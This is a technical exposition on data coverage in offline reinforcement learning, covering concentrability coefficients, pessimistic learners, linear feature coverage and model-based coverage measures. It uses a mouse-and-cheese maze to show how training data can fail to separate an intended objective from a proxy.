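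In the tree, a policy can reach any given pair at the last fork with certainty, so the sum is 2²⁰. In the single fork, the cheese is in the corner on 99 levels out of 100, and for each branch there is a policy that always takes it. The highest probability for each branch is therefore 0.99 with the cheese in the corner and 0.01 with it elsewhere, and the four probabilities add up to 2. The all-policy coefficient is 10 for log A, in which the mouse took the corner branch nine times in ten, and infinite for log B, in which it always took the corner branch. It would be 2 for a log in which the mouse took each branch half the time.

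Xie and colleagues' main result concerns online learning, where the agent gathers its own data. They study an existing algorithm, GOLF, which keeps a set of value functions that fit its experience so far, follows the one that promises the highest return, and uses what happens to shrink the set. If F is complete and returns lie between 0 and 1, its average regret over T episodes is at most about

H · √( C_cov · log|F| / T )

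with some further logarithmic factors. The algorithm never needs to know which data distribution achieves C_cov. It is enough that one exists.

The proof treats a pair as unfamiliar until the agent's accumulated probability of visiting it reaches C_cov times its share of the best dataset. Because the shares add up to 1, the total probability of visiting unfamiliar pairs over the entire run is at most 2C_cov at each time step. At the single fork, this bound is equivalent to four episodes. It limits how often unfamiliar pairs can cause large errors, however many states there are. Once a pair is familiar, past visits cover it, and a change of measure like the one for offline data limits the error.

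Coverability remains in use as a condition for exploration, for example in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), but it does not make learning easy by itself. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a learner with a class of policies but no assumptions about value functions can have no general online guarantee that is polynomial in C_cov. Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023), in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage conditions?*, note that algorithms like GOLF usually take too much computation to run because they must search the whole set of remaining functions. The theorem therefore describes how much experience could be enough, but an agent trained by ordinary methods may need far more.

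The weaker requirement that some dataset cover the optimal policy does not give a similar result. Every environment meets it, because the optimal policy's own occupancy covers that policy with a coefficient of 1. This includes the tree, where an online learner may need a hundred million trials. An offline learner benefits from such a dataset because someone has already found the good route and recorded it, whereas an online learner has to find the route itself.

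### Good coverage is not enough

The guarantee at the start of this section requires completeness as well as coverage, and Steier notes that one can rarely verify completeness in advance. In 2019 Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability could not replace completeness, but could not prove it. Foster and colleagues proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021), using an example where every policy's coefficient is at most 16 and F contains only two functions, one of which is exactly right.

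Their example can be retold as a maze with two doors. The first leads to a reward of 3/8. The second leads to one of a huge number of corridors, chosen at random from those connected to it. The remaining corridors are impossible to reach. A connected corridor ends either at a piece of cheese worth 1 or at nothing, and an unconnected one ends either in a sealed room or at nothing. The learner has to work out which of two kinds of maze it is in. (The numbers ignore discounting.)

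| | First kind of maze | Second kind of maze |
|---|---|---|
| Share of corridors connected to the second door | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a connected corridor ends at cheese | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unconnected corridor ends in the sealed room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in the sealed room (never recorded) | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of the second door | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Better door | First | Second |
| Share of corridor records that end at cheese | 1/8 | 1/8 |
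| Share of corridor records that end in the sealed room | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The log samples all corridors evenly, whether or not they are connected. It omits the reward in the sealed room, but this omission doesn't affect coverage because no policy can reach that room. In both kinds of maze, an eighth of the corridor records end at cheese, three eighths in the sealed room and half at nothing, so these proportions don't help the learner choose a door. The candidate functions don't help it tell connected corridors from unconnected ones either, because the sealed room's reward makes both equally valuable.

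Repeated visits to the same corridor would help, because a corridor that once led to cheese will do so again a quarter of the time in the first kind of maze and half the time in the second. The log also records some corridors that the second door led to, and more records of those corridors would settle the matter. But with enough corridors, hardly any appears twice. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of records needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. The usual guarantee doesn't depend on the number of states, so no guarantee of that form can hold here.

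An online learner could try the second door a few dozen times and average the results. An offline learner could do much the same if the log contained only connected corridors. The extra corridors made the data more varied but less useful, because the learner couldn't tell which ones mattered.

Foster and colleagues' first example uses data from states that no policy could reach, so they give a second example whose data come from a mixture of real policies. In the second example, the number of records must grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coefficient or the horizon. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) give a stronger result for estimating one policy's return in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*. Even with complete trajectories from a single policy, the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the horizon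 while the coefficient grows only polynomially.

Jia and colleagues also point out that the ordinary coefficient misses the effect of merging states. If every candidate function gives two states the same values, and neither state appears often enough to be studied separately, the learner can do no better than merge them, and its success then depends on coverage in the merged environment. Merging the corridors produces a maze in which the second door leads to the sealed room three eighths of the time, and the log has no records from that room.

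Bellman completeness restores the guarantee, but in this example it requires a very large function class F. Updating the first maze's value function with the second maze's transitions gives connected corridors a value of 1/2 and unconnected ones a value of 1/6. F would therefore need a separate function for every possible set of connected corridors. The number of these sets grows exponentially with the number of corridors, so the difficulty is now in log|F| instead of the coverage term.

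Other assumptions also work. One is that the data cover every state that any single transition might lead to, reachable or not. This is close to Munos's severe one-step condition and would require the log to include the sealed room. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) shows that full trajectories are enough if every policy's value function is linear in a given set of features. For online learners, *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces completeness with the ability to return to states already visited. Foster and colleagues observe that coverage and realizability are enough in deterministic environments, which include most mazes, because there is no random variation in the next state to distort the Bellman error.

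### How demanding is this as a standard of diversity?

All-policy coverage requires the agent to behave in many different ways, because the log must include the results of foolish actions as well as sensible ones. In a maze that keeps branching, no log can include enough of these results. All-policy coverage is realistic only where different routes lead back to a modest number of situations.

Covering every policy means covering everything the mouse might do in the mazes it is given, but it requires much less of the levels themselves, because no policy can change which mazes those are. At the single fork, coverability is 2 whether the cheese is away from the corner on one level in a hundred or always in the corner. If the cheese is always in the corner, a log in which the mouse takes both branches equally often has the best possible all-policy coefficient, yet it contains no level that distinguishes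 going to the cheese from going to the corner.

This follows from a general result by Xie and colleagues, who prove that coverability does not rise when the state gains features that the agent's actions cannot influence. They had irrelevant noise in mind, and the result is welcome there because a designer shouldn't have to cover every wallpaper. But coverability doesn't depend on rewards. If the cheese doesn't block the mouse's way, its position is also a feature that the mouse cannot influence, so the theorem applies to it just as it does to the wallpaper.

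The omission matters once the levels change. If one training level in a hundred is distinguishing and the log contains each branch equally often, leaving the corner branch for the cheese has a share of 0.005 in the log. In deployment, every level is distinguishing and the cheese policy makes this move every time, so its ratio is 1/0.005 = 200. If the cheese had always been in the corner during training, the share would be zero and the ratio infinite.

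## When is it enough to cover one good policy?

All-policy coverage was necessary because the learner picked the policy with the highest estimated return, even if it had hardly any data about that policy. A learner can avoid this by ranking policies by a high-confidence lower bound on their return instead of the estimate itself. This approach, called pessimism, needs only single-policy coverage. If the data cover one good policy, the learner can find a policy that is nearly as good.

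### Three branches

Suppose a mouse can take one of three branches, and a log records how often each led to cheese.

| Branch | Visits | Share of visits that found cheese | Penalty | Lower bound | True chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.68 | 0.155 | 0.525 | 0.7 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1.094 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Third | 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.049 | 0.561 | 0.6 |

A learner that trusts the highest estimate takes the second branch and has a regret of 0.4. A pessimistic learner first subtracts a penalty from each estimate. The penalties in the table follow a formula used by Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*:

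b = √( log(2A/δ) / (2N) )

where A is the number of branches and N is the number of visits to the branch. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every estimate is within its penalty of the truth. (The second lower bound comes out slightly negative, so the table raises it to 0.) The pessimistic learner takes the third branch, which has the highest lower bound, and its regret is 0.1.

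It has not found the best branch, but a short proof limits how much it can lose. Write R for a branch's true value, R⁻ for its lower bound, a* for the best branch and â for the chosen one. If the lower bounds are valid, then

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(â)
≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*)

The first line holds because the chosen branch is worth at least its lower bound, and the second holds because no branch has a higher lower bound than the chosen one. The result depends only on the uncertainty about the best branch, which here is 0.7 − 0.525 = 0.175, so it is the same whether the log has two visits to the second branch or none.

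By contrast, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any log of 500 or more records, there is a problem in which the best option makes up over 90 per cent of the data, but choosing the option with the highest estimate still has an expected regret of nearly 0.3.

As Steier points out, pessimism reverses the usual advice for online learning, which is to add a bonus for uncertainty. An online mouse that overrated the second branch would try it a few more times and correct the mistake, but an offline learner can't test its estimates this way.

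### From branches to policies

In a longer maze, the learner could try to subtract the error bound given earlier, which grows with √C_π, from each policy's estimated return. But it can't calculate C_π, because a policy's occupancy depends on transitions the learner doesn't know. Jiang and Xie describe a three-step method that avoids this calculation by using the version space, the set of value functions that fit the data within statistical error.

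1. For each policy π in the class Π, keep every function in F whose mean squared Bellman error on the data, after the subtraction for noise, is at most a threshold ε₀. The threshold is about V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ)/n, which is large enough that the true value function Q^π almost always survives.
2. Let J⁻(π) be the lowest return that any surviving function assigns to π. Since Q^π is one of the survivors, J⁻(π) is no higher than the true return J(π).
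3. Output the policy with the highest J⁻.

The proof for the branches now applies to policies, with J in place of R. Let π_cp be the policy used for comparison. All that remains is to bound how far J⁻(π_cp) can fall below J(π_cp). The function that gives the lowest return has a true mean squared Bellman error of at most 2ε₀ on the data. The telescoping identity and the change-of-measure lemma turn this into a gap of at most √(2ε₀ C_π_cp)/(1 − γ). So, up to a constant factor, the chosen policy π̂ satisfies

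J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C_π_cp · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

This is the all-policy bound with one policy's coefficient in place of the largest in the class. The learner doesn't need that coefficient as an input, because it appears only in the analysis.

The comparison policy doesn't have to be optimal. If the best route through a maze has a coefficient of a million and a slightly longer route has a coefficient of 2, the learner is still guaranteed to do about as well as the longer route.

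Pessimism also relaxes the assumptions about F. Realizability must still hold for every policy, since otherwise J⁻ might not be a lower bound. But Bellman completeness is necessary only for the comparison policy, where the lower bound must also be close to the policy's true value. For any other policy, a lower bound that is far too low does no harm.

Log A from the forked maze illustrates the guarantee. On levels where the cheese is not in the corner, suppose the learner considers two values for the branch that leads to the cheese, the true value of 1 and a false value of 0. That branch makes up 0.001 of the records in log A, so the function that assigns it 0 has a mean squared error of 0.001. Once the error threshold falls below 0.001, the learner rejects that function and keeps only the true one. The lower bounds are then 1 for the policy that goes to the cheese and 0.99 for the policy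 that goes to the corner, so the learner chooses the cheese.

In log B, the mouse never took that branch, so both functions remain candidates however long the log is. Both policies have a lower bound of 0.99, and the learner has no reason to prefer either. The guarantee still holds, but it only ensures that the learned policy is about as good as the corner policy, so the learner may return the corner policy itself.

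The learner's choice of policy can also depend on whether it is pessimistic about return or regret. Jiang and Xie note that the policy with the best worst-case return may differ from the one with the smallest worst-case regret. With log B, the cheese policy has no regret under either function, because the log shows that the corner earns nothing on those levels. The corner policy could have a regret of 0.01, so a learner that minimises worst-case regret would choose the cheese policy.

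Now suppose a third function, which gives the unrecorded branch a value of −1, also fits the data. The cheese policy's worst-case return drops to 0.98, and a learner that is pessimistic about return goes to the corner. The worst-case regret is now 0.01 for both policies, and choosing between the branches at random on those levels would halve it.

### Value iteration with a penalty

Taken literally, the version-space method requires a search through every policy and every candidate function. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse a method that works more like the three branches. For an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, it starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step h it calculates

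Q̂(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

where Γ is a penalty for uncertainty about that state-action pair at that step. It cuts the result off at 0 and at the largest return still possible, picks the action with the highest value in each state, and passes that value back to the previous step.

If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error at every pair and step, then the regret is at most

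2 Σₕ E_{π*}[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)]

where the average is over the paths that the optimal policy π* takes. Penalties elsewhere drop out. The factor of 2 arises because an estimate may already be too low by the full amount of the penalty before the learner subtracts it.

With a separate estimate for each pair, the penalty shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. The learner can therefore do much better than the agent that produced the log. Take a maze with 20 forks, where the branches rejoin after each fork and each correct turn earns 1/20. A mouse that turns at random earns about 0.5 on average and makes all 20 correct turns about once in a million runs. But 1,000 of its runs contain about 500 records of each correct turn, and the learner can combine them into a route that earns 1.

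Jin and colleagues assume nothing about how well the data cover the environment, and they allow the data collector to have changed policy in response to earlier results. If the best route is missing from the data, their bound still holds but is too large to be useful. However, they assume that the data come from the same environment in which the policy will act, and a change in the mix of levels violates that assumption.

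They also prove a lower bound for linear environments, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features. For any learner, there is an environment and a dataset on which its regret is as large as the upper bound, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon. So no method, pessimistic or otherwise, can make up for missing data about the best policy.

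According to Jiang and Xie's 2025 survey, deep reinforcement learning has no faithful version of either method. Penalised value iteration requires a valid error bound at every state-action pair, which is hard to get from a neural network. A common substitute treats the network's last layer as fixed features and applies the formula for linear environments, but the guarantee no longer holds. The version-space method requires finding the worst surviving function for each policy. This means minimising and maximising over networks at once, which is difficult to tune. Practical versions use step-by-step updates instead, but these can settle the values of later steps before pessimism about the start affects them, which also breaks the guarantee.

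Another popular method penalises the learner for choosing actions that the logged policy rarely chose. The usual penalty is the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. It is weak because it is only about 6.9 even when the learner makes an action 1,000 times as likely as it was in the log. The penalty also controls only the whole-trajectory ratio, which makes importance sampling unreliable over many steps.

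### From imitation to offline learning

C* denotes the coefficient of the optimal policy. If C* = 1, the log contains only expert behaviour, and a learner can copy it. As C* grows, the log may contain more poor behaviour, and the learner has to use the rewards to tell good actions from bad. Rashidinejad and colleagues treat these cases as two ends of one range and ask whether a single pessimistic method can perform well across that range without being given C*.

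They study bandits, which have one state and one decision; contextual bandits, which have several states but still only one decision, as in the forked maze; and full Markov decision processes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bounds on expected regret with N records and S states are as follows.

| Problem | Pessimistic learner | Best that any learner can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, C* below 2 | √(C*/N) | Falls exponentially with N |
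| Bandit, C* of 2 or more | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| Contextual bandit with at least two states | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | The same |
| Decision process, C* within about 1/N of 1 | S/((1 − γ)⁴N) | At least √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |
| Decision process, larger C* | √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | At least √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |

The transition is clearest in the contextual bandit. With 100 states and 10,000 records, the regret bound is 0.01 for C* = 1, about 0.04 for C* = 1.1 and 0.11 for C* = 2. Halving the bound takes twice as many records with expert data (C* = 1) and about four times as many at C* = 2.

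The S/N term comes from states where the right action never appears in the log. The other term comes from states where poor actions are about as common in the log as the right one, so the learner must compare their rewards. The share of the problem made up of these states is at most roughly C* − 1. Elsewhere the right action is far more common than the others, so its penalty is much smaller than theirs and the learner chooses it almost automatically.

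Copying the most common action is a good strategy in a bandit with C* below 2. The best action then makes up more than half of the data, and the chance that another action is more common falls exponentially as the amount of data grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no single setting of the penalty achieves both this rate and the best rate for larger C*. With two or more states, copying can fail even when C* is below 2, because the wrong action may be more common in some states no matter how much data is collected. For any C* between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem in which the regret from copying never falls below C* − 1.

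Log A has the same defect. When the cheese was away from the corner, the mouse still took the corner branch nine times in ten. A learner that copies the most common action will always go to the corner, no matter how long the log is.

A pessimistic learner needs only three records of the mouse finding cheese on the other branch to choose that branch. With four state-action pairs and the same 95 per cent confidence, the penalty for three visits is 0.92, so the branch has a lower bound of 0.08. The corner branch has a lower bound of 0 because it never earned anything on those levels. About 3,000 runs of log A would supply the three records.

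For full decision processes, the upper bound on the number of records needed can be well above the lower bound, by a factor of 100 when γ = 0.9. Rashidinejad and colleagues expected a penalty based on variance to remove this gap. Their own penalty allows for the largest possible variation in the next state's value, even where there is little or none. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews variance-based penalties. The main term of the resulting bound multiplies a measure of coverage by the actual variation in rewards and next-state values. In a deterministic maze that term is zero, so records of a few visits can be very informative.

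The other gap occurs when C* is slightly above 1, where the upper bound contains C* but the lower bound has C* − 1. As a result, the upper bound doesn't shrink smoothly towards the imitation rate as C* approaches 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured that this gap came from their analysis and not from the algorithm. They confirmed this for a three-step example, but the general case is harder because the learner's choice in one state also depends on its estimates for later states.

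### When covering one policy is not enough

Jiang and Xie describe a method by Zhan and colleagues (2022) that does not need Bellman completeness. The method looks for the optimal policy's occupancy and the optimal values together, as the primal and dual solutions of one linear programme, so it never has to evaluate other policies. It needs one candidate set that contains the optimal values and another that contains the ratio d^π*/μ.

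In the earlier maze with two doors, the learner couldn't tell which corridors were connected. The second set can supply that information, because when the second door is the better one, the ratio is positive for connected corridors and zero for the rest. However, the number of records needed grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the regret takes 64 times as many. Jiang and Xie add that faster rates often require further assumptions.

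The task may also require broader coverage. Suppose the mouse must find cheese while keeping its expected number of collisions below a limit. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, explain that a common approach repeatedly adjusts the weight on the constraint according to how badly the current policy violates it. The learner then needs accurate estimates for every intermediate policy, including ones the data don't cover. Their method avoids these evaluations and needs coverage only of an optimal policy, with a number of records that grows as 1/ε². But its candidate sets must contain the value functions of every policy, as well as the optimal policy's occupancy ratio.

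In a game between two opponents, covering the pair of equilibrium policies is not enough. According to Jiang and Xie, it is sufficient for the data to also cover what happens when either player departs from equilibrium and the other does not. Without such data, the learner can't tell whether a player would gain by departing.

### Training without pessimism

Most reinforcement learning agents act on their estimates without subtracting anything for uncertainty. Single-policy coverage (a small C*) limits how much such an agent underestimates the best policy, but not how much it overestimates the policy it chooses, so a performance guarantee still requires all-policy coverage.

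An online agent can correct its overestimates by acting on them, but only in the levels it trains on. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the agent never discovers that it overestimates the value of an empty corner.

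## Can coverage be measured only where it matters to the learner?

In log B the mouse always took the corner branch, so the log doesn't show what the other branch pays when the cheese is there, and the cheese policy's coefficient is infinite. But the log leaves that reward open only if the learner treats each branch on each kind of level as a separate unknown. Suppose it assumes instead that the reward for a walk has the form

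reward = w₁ × (reached the cheese) + w₂ × (reached the corner)

where each bracket is 1 or 0 and the weights are unknown. The same log now settles the matter. On ordinary levels the mouse reaches both and earns 1, so w₁ + w₂ = 1. On the other levels it reaches only the corner and earns nothing, so w₂ = 0. The cheese must therefore be worth 1, even at the end of a branch that the mouse never took.

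The density ratio d^π/μ depends only on two distributions. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) points out that the ratio ignores the set of functions the learner considers, so it doesn't precisely capture a dataset's quality. A gap in the data matters only if some candidate function can be accurate on the data but wrong in the gap.

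### Two ratios of errors

The earlier bound on the error in a policy's estimated return used C_π for one purpose, to limit how much larger the mean squared Bellman error could be under the policy than on the data. Jiang and Xie therefore replace C_π with the largest value that this ratio takes for any function in F:

C_sq = max over f in F of E_{d^π}[e_f²] / E_μ[e_f²]

where e_f is the Bellman error of f. By the change-of-measure lemma, this squared-error ratio is never larger than C_π. The two are equal if the errors can follow any pattern at all.

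An even smaller ratio is possible because the telescoping identity involves only the average error, in which positive and negative errors can cancel:

C_avg = max over f in F of (E_{d^π}[e_f])² / E_μ[e_f²]

This average-error ratio never exceeds C_sq, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. If the errors can follow any pattern, it equals the average squared density ratio, which was 1.2 for the cheese policy and log A.

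Both ratios have simple formulas when F is linear, meaning that every candidate has the form f(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a list of k features and w is a list of k weights. If F is also Bellman complete, the Bellman error of every candidate has the same form, u · φ(s, a), for some list u. Write Λ_μ for the feature covariance matrix of the data, whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of features i and j. (Strictly, a covariance would first subtract the averages.) The mean squared error on the data is then uᵀΛ_μu. With Λ_π for the same matrix under the policy's occupancy and φ̄ for the policy's average features,

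C_sq ≤ max over u of (uᵀ Λ_π u) / (uᵀ Λ_μ u)

C_avg ≤ φ̄ᵀ Λ_μ⁻¹ φ̄

The second formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives (u · φ̄)² ≤ (uᵀΛ_μu)(φ̄ᵀΛ_μ⁻¹φ̄) for every u. So estimating a policy's return requires data that cover only the direction of the policy's average features.

With the training mix of levels, the cheese policy and log B have a squared-error ratio of 1.11 and an average-error ratio of 1.02, but an infinite density ratio. The reverse can't happen, since *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) proves that density coverage always implies feature coverage. Measuring coverage through features therefore never makes a guarantee worse.

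### The mouse's covariance matrix

Suppose the designer collects more balanced data than log B. On distinguishing levels, half of the recorded walks end at the cheese and half at the corner. On ordinary levels, every recorded walk ends at both, because the cheese is in the corner. The learner predicts the reward for a complete walk from two features, whether the walk reached the cheese and whether it reached the corner. This is ordinary linear regression with only one step.

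The features are (1, 1) in a share 1 − α of the data, (1, 0) in a share α/2 and (0, 1) in a share α/2. Averaging the products gives

Λ_μ = (1 − α) J + (α/2) I

where J is the two-by-two matrix of ones and I is the identity matrix.

In deployment every level is distinguishing, and a policy that fetches the cheese always has the features (1, 0). Because these never vary, the two formulas give the same number. To calculate it, split (1, 0) into half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The matrix multiplies the first direction by 2 − 3α/2 and the second by α/2, so its inverse divides by those amounts. The result is

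φ̄ᵀ Λ_μ⁻¹ φ̄ = 1/(4 − 3α) + 1/α

| Share of distinguishing levels in training (α) | Density ratio in deployment | Feature coefficient in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 10.3 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100.3 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,000.3 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

The feature coefficient is about half the density ratio because, on a distinguishing level, a walk to the corner is as informative as a walk to the cheese. The walk to the corner reveals w₂, and the ordinary levels have already fixed the sum of the two weights, so the learner can work out the other weight.

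If rewards are noisy, the coefficient determines how precisely the learner can estimate the policy's return. With n walks and noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error is about σ√(coefficient/n). For σ = 0.5, α = 0.01 and 10,000 walks, this error is 0.05. Without noise, the learner can find both weights from one ordinary level and one distinguishing level, but the designer must generate 100 levels on average to get the first distinguishing one.

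Nearly all of the coefficient comes from the direction (1, −1), which is the difference between the intended objective, with weights (1, 0), and the proxy, with weights (0, 1). The two objectives predict the same reward on every ordinary level, so the mean squared difference between their predictions is only α on the training data but 1 in deployment. When α = 0, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data, including 5 for the cheese and −4 for the corner.

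The same data would cover the policy well if deployment resembled training. On ordinary levels the policy's features are (1, 1), and the coefficient is about 1 for any small α. Even with α = 0, uncertainty about the difference between the weights is harmless on these levels, because only their sum affects the reward.

The choice between the two ratios matters for a third policy, in which the mouse tosses a coin in deployment to decide between the cheese and the corner. Its average features are (½, ½), which have no component along (1, −1), so the average-error ratio is only about 0.25. The learner can estimate this policy's return even if α = 0, because the return is half the reward on ordinary levels whichever objective is right. The squared-error ratio is still 1/α, because the learner could be badly wrong about each destination. Jiang and Xie note that the average-error ratio guarantees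 an accurate estimate of the return but not an accurate value function. A small average-error ratio is therefore weak evidence that training has separated two objectives.

Some theorems require a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of Λ_μ, which is the smallest factor by which the matrix scales any vector. Such a bound limits both ratios for every policy, so it is the feature version of all-policy coverage. In the mouse's case the smallest eigenvalue is α/2. The smallest eigenvalue is an awkward measure of diversity because doubling every feature quadruples it, even though the data and the coefficient φ̄ᵀΛ_μ⁻¹φ̄ stay the same.

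### When the reward comes later

The linear formulas assume Bellman completeness. In a one-step problem, this assumption requires nothing beyond realizability, but with several steps, good feature coverage can be useless without completeness.

Suppose the value of every state is an unknown number θ times a single feature. A door has a feature of 0.9 and leads, without any reward, to a room with a feature of 1, where the mouse collects a reward of θ and stops. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation at the door is

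0.9θ = 0 + 0.9 × θ

This is true for every θ, so even a million records of the mouse passing through the door would not help us estimate θ if the log omitted the reward in the room. Feature coverage still looks excellent, because the average squared feature in the data is 0.81, which gives the room a coefficient of 1/0.81, or about 1.2. Realizability holds but completeness fails, because updating a wrong value of θ gives the right value for the room and the wrong one for the door.

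Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that noise can make the number of samples needed to estimate a policy's return proportional to (k/2)^H, where k is the number of features and H is the number of steps. This holds even if every policy's value function is linear in the features and the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix is as large as possible.

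Their construction with 8 features and 20 steps can be pictured as a building with 20 floors, each with four ordinary rooms and a landing. The log covers the ordinary rooms evenly and omits the landings.

1. The features of a landing are half the sum of the features of the four rooms on its floor (for one of the two possible actions). Since the four rooms are equally valuable for that action, linearity makes the landing worth twice as much as any one of them.
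2. That action leads from each room to the landing on the next floor. A room is therefore worth twice as much as a room one floor further on.
3. On the last floor each room pays 1 or −1, either with equal chances or with a difference of about one in a million between the two.
4. Twenty doublings turn that difference into a value of 1 for a mouse that starts on the first landing. If the chances are equal, the value is 0.

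To tell these two cases apart, a learner must detect a bias of one in a million, which takes on the order of a trillion samples. The feature coefficient for a landing is only 8, but the error doubles on every floor.

This building has only 200 state-action pairs, so a log that sampled all of them evenly, landings included, would make the problem easy. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) proves that a better log is not always enough. Someone who knows every candidate environment, but not which one is real, picks the best set of pairs to record, and the learner receives the exact reward and transition probabilities for each pair. In discounted problems without a fixed end, the number of pairs needed still grows roughly as (1/(1 − γ))^k. For γ = 0.99 and 11 features, evaluating a policy takes more than a billion pairs by Zanette's formula.

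The cancellation at the door causes this. With one feature, the designer could avoid it by recording a state whose feature is above 0.9. With many features, the informative states lie in a small region around an unknown direction, and there are exponentially many regions to check. An online learner can find the right region by observing which states come next. In one of Zanette's problems, it needs only to try as many policies as there are features.

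Neither result applies to the mouse's regression, because the log contains the reward for each complete walk, so no next state's value can cancel the information or magnify an error. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary least squares succeeds when H = 1, and Zanette notes that one exact observation in each independent feature direction is enough in that case. These guarantees don't cover a mouse that estimates values square by square. For longer problems, Wang and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough to restore a guarantee. The first is completeness together with good feature coverage. The second is a mismatch between the data and the policy that is small enough at each step for the product of the mismatches to stay bounded.

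### Coverage along a predicted path

These examples don't show how to measure coverage when F is linear and realizable but not complete. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) provides such a measure for LSTDQ, a standard method that estimates the weights by solving one set of linear equations. The measure, called feature-dynamics coverage, can be calculated in four steps.

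1. Use the data to find the matrix B that best predicts the next features from the present ones.
2. Start from the policy's average features at the first step and apply B repeatedly to predict its average features at every later step.
3. Add up these predictions with the same discounting as in the occupancy. Call the result m.
4. Calculate mᵀ Λ_μ⁻¹ m.

(If the discounted sum in the third step diverges, a direct matrix formula can still give a finite coefficient.)

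The coefficient therefore measures coverage along a path that a simplified model predicts, which may differ from the policy's real path. In the building with 20 floors, a mouse that walks from landing to landing has features of constant size. But B, which comes only from records of the ordinary rooms, doubles the features on every floor. By the last floor the prediction is about 500,000 times too large, so coverage along the predicted path is extremely poor. In the door example, B is 1/0.9, which exactly offsets the discount, and the coefficient is infinite.

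Several earlier measures are special cases. If γ = 0, only the first step counts and the formula is the one for the mouse. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the coefficient is the average squared density ratio. If the features only identify groups of merged states, it measures coverage in the merged environment, as in the work by Jia and colleagues. Under Bellman completeness, B predicts the average next features exactly, so the predicted path is the real one and the coefficient is φ̄ᵀΛ_μ⁻¹φ̄.

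The result does not require completeness, but it still requires linear functions and applies to evaluating a given policy, not to choosing among many. Amortila and colleagues also prove a version in which every quantity in the coefficient comes from the data and the known starting distribution. The bound in this version depends on the number of features, while the leading term of the first version's bound does not.

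### Coverage of candidate models

A learner can consider a set of complete models of the environment instead of value functions. In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) show that a pessimistic learner that does this can compete with any policy the data cover, without Bellman completeness, as long as the set contains the true model. They acknowledge that having the true model in the set is usually a stronger assumption than having the true value function in F.

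Their measure of coverage, which later work calls robust concentrability, compares each model's errors under the policy with its errors on the data:

C_rob(π) = max over models m of E_{d^π}[TV(m, m*)²] / E_μ[TV(m, m*)²]

Here m* is the true model, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. By the change-of-measure lemma, C_rob is at most C_π. C_rob can be much smaller if the environment has a known structure. For example, suppose a state has six components with ten values each, and each component changes independently of the others. In evenly spread data, any one combination of values appears once in a million records, but each value of each component appears once in ten. Uehara and Sun show that in such environments the ratios for the separate components are enough.

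For simplicity, they assume that the learner already knows the reward function, which removes the uncertainty about whether the cheese or the corner is rewarded. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to models that also predict rewards. It computes the policy's visits in the candidate model instead of the true one, which makes no difference in a one-step problem. Suppose the mouse has only two candidate models, one in which the cheese is rewarded and one in which the corner is. The models disagree about every walk on a distinguishing level and agree about all other walks. The coefficient in deployment is 1/α, almost the same as in the linear calculation.

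Ni and colleagues also define Bayesian concentrability, which replaces the worst model with an average over the learner's posterior, the probabilities it gives to the models after seeing the data:

C_Bayes(π) = E_m E_{d^π}[TV(m, m*)²] / E_m E_μ[TV(m, m*)²]

This is never larger than the worst ratio among models with positive posterior probability, and it can be finite when that ratio is infinite. But a finite value doesn't mean that the data have excluded the proxy. Suppose α = 0 and the posterior gives equal weight to the true model, the corner model and a third model in which cheese is rewarded only nine times in ten. The corner model's squared error is 1 for the cheese policy in deployment and 0 on the training data, while the third model's is 0.01 on both. The coefficient is therefore 1.01/0.01 = 101. It is finite only because the third model is slightly wrong about the training data.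 More training data would lower the third model's weight but leave the corner model as probable as the true one. Once the third model's weight is a hundredth of the corner model's, the coefficient is about 10,000.

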